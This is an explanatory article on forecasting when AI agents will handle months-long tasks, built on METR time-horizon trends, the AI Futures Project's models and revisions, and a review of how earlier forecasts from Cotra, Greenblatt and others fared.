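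The rows for real work assume that horizons there are a tenth as long as on tests, which adds 3.3 doublings. If they were a fifth as long, the dates would be one doubling time earlier, and if they were a fifteenth as long, the dates would be about 0.6 doubling times later. The last row is the least certain, because the evidence for the tenfold gap comes from 50% success rates.

Newer starting points change the dates less than one might expect. In mid-2026, METR's time-horizon page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a published horizon, so forecasters have had to rely on estimates such as Benjamin Todd's benchmark estimate of 30 to 40 hours. If the best horizon was 35 hours in October 2026, the dates in the top row become December 2027 and January 2029.

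A forecaster can also start from real work, without applying the discount. OpenAI's success rates for October 2026 imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes on its own research tasks and a doubling time of about five months. Reaching 500 hours would take 7.8 more doublings, which gives a date of January 2030. That falls between the two dates in the table's third row, so the two methods roughly agree.

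### Choosing the target

There is no agreed horizon at which AI becomes able to do a particular job, so forecasters have to choose one. Kwa and colleagues chose a working month, partly because Ngo's one-month AGI would have to beat people at founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. The AI Futures Project quotes this reason.

The AI Futures Project instead forecasts when AI will be able to replace certain workers, and uses time horizons only as evidence. Its forecasts have used several milestones, which journalists often treat as interchangeable.

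| Milestone | Definition | Does it require planning over months? |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Codes at least as well as the best humans | Not necessarily |
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Not necessarily |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably, within AI research |
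| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Yes |

An Automated Coder could arrive before agents can plan over months. A company might be happy to lose its engineers if agents reliably completed tickets that take a day or two, while human researchers kept track of the six-month plan. Agents could also become able to plan over months before an Automated Coder arrives. They might finish half of the three-month software projects they attempt, and the company would still want engineers for the rest.

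A Superhuman AI Researcher is closer to an AI that plans over months, because it would have to take over from the people who now direct research programmes of that length. But it would only have to do this in AI research, where experiments often give results within days, so its arrival would not prove that an AI could run a shop for six months.

The forecast date depends as much on the kind of task as on the milestone. In early 2026, Redwood Research predicted that by the end of the year AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. In the same post, it expected the 90% horizon on those tasks to be only hours or days. A forecast of a three-month horizon that doesn't specify the kind of task and the success rate could therefore refer to a date that has already passed or one in the 2030s.

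### From one date to a range of dates

Each input to the formula is uncertain, so forecasters usually run a simulation. They give each input a probability distribution, then draw one value from each distribution and calculate a date, repeating the draw and calculation thousands of times. The share of dates that fall before the end of 2028, for example, is the forecast probability that AI will reach the target by then.

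A simple version uses two equally likely doubling times (3.6 and 7 months) and two equally likely discounts for real work (none and tenfold). The four combinations give waits of 18, 30, 35 and 58 months from April 2026. That means a 25% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 75% by the end of 2029. The longest wait ends in 2031.

The results are lopsided, with the shortest wait 14 months below the midpoint of about 32 months and the longest 26 months above it. This is because the formula multiplies its inputs, so a slow doubling time adds more delay when many doublings remain. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gives another reason for a long late tail: computing power and research staff are likely to grow more slowly in later years.

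#### The AI 2027 model

The model behind the AI 2027 scenario was a simulation of this kind that forecast when superhuman coders would arrive. The AI Futures Project asked experts and experienced forecasters to estimate each input. The simulation let growth accelerate, both because general planning skills might carry over to longer tasks and because AI might speed up research before it was superhuman. It also included slower growth in computing power from 2029 and a delay between building an AI system and deploying it.

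The experts were extremely unsure about the target. One thought that AI would need a horizon of about six weeks to match the best coders, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours. The upper limit is 250 times the lower, a gap of about eight doublings. At four months per doubling, uncertainty about the target alone spreads the date over about 32 months.

Eli Lifland, the group's own forecaster, had an upper limit of 1,200 years because he was unsure whether METR's tasks were a good guide to real work. He thought that a horizon of a few months in real life might require one that long on METR's scale. For three working months, that would be a discount of about 4,800-fold, compared with the tenfold discount in the table above.

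Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, a METR employee who took part, both put the single most likely year around 2027, which is how the scenario got its name. The median, the date with a 50% chance on either side, was October 2027 for Jurkovic, December 2028 for Lifland and January 2032 for a team from the forecasting company FutureSearch. All three forecasts used the same structure, so the four-year gap between the earliest and latest medians came from their inputs.

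#### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this model with its *AI Futures Model*, which predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the change came from the group's lower estimate of how much AI would help with AI research before coding was fully automated.

The new model still used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. By August 2026, the group saw this as a serious weakness. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how quickly horizons should rise with more compute, so their dates can be very far apart.

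The group now prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1. Suppose AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months. If full automation corresponds to an uplift of 10, the extra has to grow from 0.5 to 9, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 25 months. This method avoids choosing a horizon, but the forecaster still has to decide what uplift counts as full automation. Uplift is also hard to measure, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

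A METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model in February 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the simplified version's target as near-full automation of AI research and development, which is again different from an agent that can complete a months-long project.

### The November 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project moved its dates much earlier after METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took the report to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That figure comes from dividing the new pace, which is twice the old one, by the pace that METR's figures imply without AI, which is 1.2 times the old one.

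All the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, as Mowshowitz notes in a roundup of reactions to METR's report.

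The group used several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose good ideas and experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
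| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's report | February 2027 |

To get the last date, Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because the runs that met only the November condition tended to grow faster.

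Filtering makes sense if the model is basically right, but there is reason to doubt that. In August, even the version with Kokotajlo's inputs gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The filtered forecast therefore depends on a small set of unusual runs. Some may match the report for the wrong reasons, such as an unrealistic value for one input that happened to produce fast growth at the right time. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

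The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than the table suggests, because most of them use the recent acceleration at Anthropic in some form. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest influence on their forecasts. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates would move later together. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3, and with 80% of that coming from AI, the AI-driven part would be only about 1.2.

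Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) gives an even earlier date. Using what she calls the naive extrapolation, she calculates that AI would reach superintelligence within a year if each improvement in AI keeps speeding up the next one.

### More cautious forecasts

Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction but that some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reasons that small differences in how quickly growth accelerates lead to large differences in the date. He adds that people who updated sharply in November should have done so months earlier, because AI companies had already been describing this pace of progress.

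Other sceptics doubt the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one who thinks METR's report "is missing too much" because Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence. Cotra also called for far more concrete evidence. According to Mother Jones, most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still think they are a few years away.

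Naam objects that influential forecasts have AI completing tasks by 2027 that would take people years, while the 80% horizon for real work inside OpenAI is still measured in minutes.

Taken literally, his figures would put months-long planning around the start of 2044. A 500-hour task is 10.9 doublings from OpenAI's 16 minutes, and each doubling would take 19 months.

However, this date depends on a small difference in the data. If agents had completed 32% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, with a doubling time of just over six months. Oddly, this slightly worse result would bring the date forward by 12 years, to early 2032, because it makes the fitted curve steeper and raises its estimate of success on short tasks. The 50% horizon is a much better basis for a date from these data, and it gives 2030.

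### How earlier forecasts did

#### The March 2025 trend

When Kwa and colleagues published their trend in March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. The table extends that horizon using two doubling times, the seven months they measured over the whole period and the roughly four months that seemed to apply from 2024.

| Model | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | METR's estimate |
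|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 50 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2 h 26 min | 4 h 45 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 h 17 min | 8 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 hours | 11 hours | About 16 hours |

(The estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate METR's March 2026 correction.)

After 14 months, the prediction from the seven-month doubling trend was too low by a factor of four. It predicted 3 hours 17 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, well below even the bottom of METR's interval, about five hours. The fitted line would have given a lower prediction still, since the starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was already above it. The four-month doubling rate was much more accurate, with errors within the normal uncertainty for a single model.

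Kwa and colleagues forecast that AI would manage month-long tasks sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031. It is too early to check that forecast, but the range now looks too late. A working month is 3.4 doublings up from 16 hours, so at the recent rate AI would reach it in about April 2027. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach it in spring 2028, just before their range begins.

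#### Forecasts that were too fast in 2025

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had found the arguments for very fast AI progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but METR's figure for GPT-5 at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon.

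AI 2027 also projected faster growth in horizons than occurred. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter read the scenario's accelerating curve as giving an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had 25 minutes, and the commenter doubted that any model that year would have eight times as much. None did, and the best models still had 80% horizons of about half an hour when the year ended. By Naam's figures, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in April 2026, about four months late. Another commenter pointed out that AI 2027 projected that models would score 85% on a software benchmark by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%.

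On other measures, the scenario did well. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 to be about one month late, but acknowledged that these were the easiest to verify. A forecast for a few months ahead also mostly describes products that companies are already building, so its accuracy is little evidence that a forecast for several years ahead will be accurate.

#### Cotra's forecast for 2026

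On January 14, 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra withdrew the forecast. She gave less weight to the exact estimate than to the model's results on the hardest tasks in the suite. It had solved at least once 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and agents elsewhere were completing well-specified projects that would take people weeks. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of their 24-hour tasks after ten more months. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed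 100 hours by the end of the year.

Cotra was right that her January median was too low, but she may have overcorrected with her new guess. A horizon of 16 hours in April, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 75 hours in December. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is above her January median but within her original range, and far below 100 hours. METR's older suite can't show which of her guesses is better.

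#### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published its reasons each time it has revised its forecasts, so readers can see how stable the forecasts are.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Lifland | Superhuman coder | December 2028 |
| December 2025, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| Early 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
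| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | Around the end of 2028 |
| November 2026, all forecasters | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the milestones differ. Still, the group moved the harder milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher, to an earlier date than it had given the easier one, Automated Coder, 11 months before. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) alone moved Kokotajlo's median by more than a year.

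The December 2025 revision also changed an important input in the wrong direction, lowering the group's estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. The group's first comparison of AI 2027 with events had found AI's effect on research to be only 17% of what the scenario predicted. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of this change is probably real, but part may come from measuring it differently, since the earlier comparison was made without access to Anthropic's internal data.

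Others missed this acceleration too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Learning from the errors

Since early 2026, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Moving every date earlier to correct for this could be a mistake. In 2025 the fastest forecasts were too fast, and a forecaster who responded by assuming slower growth would have done worse in 2026. Forecasters who update on METR's report have also already made part of the correction, so adding another could count the same evidence twice.

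The errors are more informative about how wide a forecast should be. A single outcome to which a model assigned a probability below 4% doesn't prove the model wrong, but it is strong evidence against it if a reasonable alternative made the outcome much more likely. If an alternative model had assigned the speed-up a 40% chance, forecasters who had considered the two models equally likely should now consider the alternative more than ten times as likely as the original.

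A few successes would not make a forecaster reliable either, because forecasts of AI progress tend to succeed or fail together. A forecast of time horizons, one of maths scores and one of company revenue all depend on how good the next few models are. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much this matters. If the errors of *n* forecasts have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is about as informative as this many independent forecasts:

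effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 between them are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts. Someone who made ten correct predictions about AI in 2026 may therefore have made only about one good guess, that progress would be fast.

A good forecasting record also doesn't show which growth curve is right, since steady and accelerating growth predicted similar horizons for early 2026. The forecasts with the best record so far concern tasks that take people hours. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave about a 6% chance of much more powerful AI arriving by early 2027, which is only months away. The earliest dates forecast for months-long planning are later that year, so they can't be checked yet.
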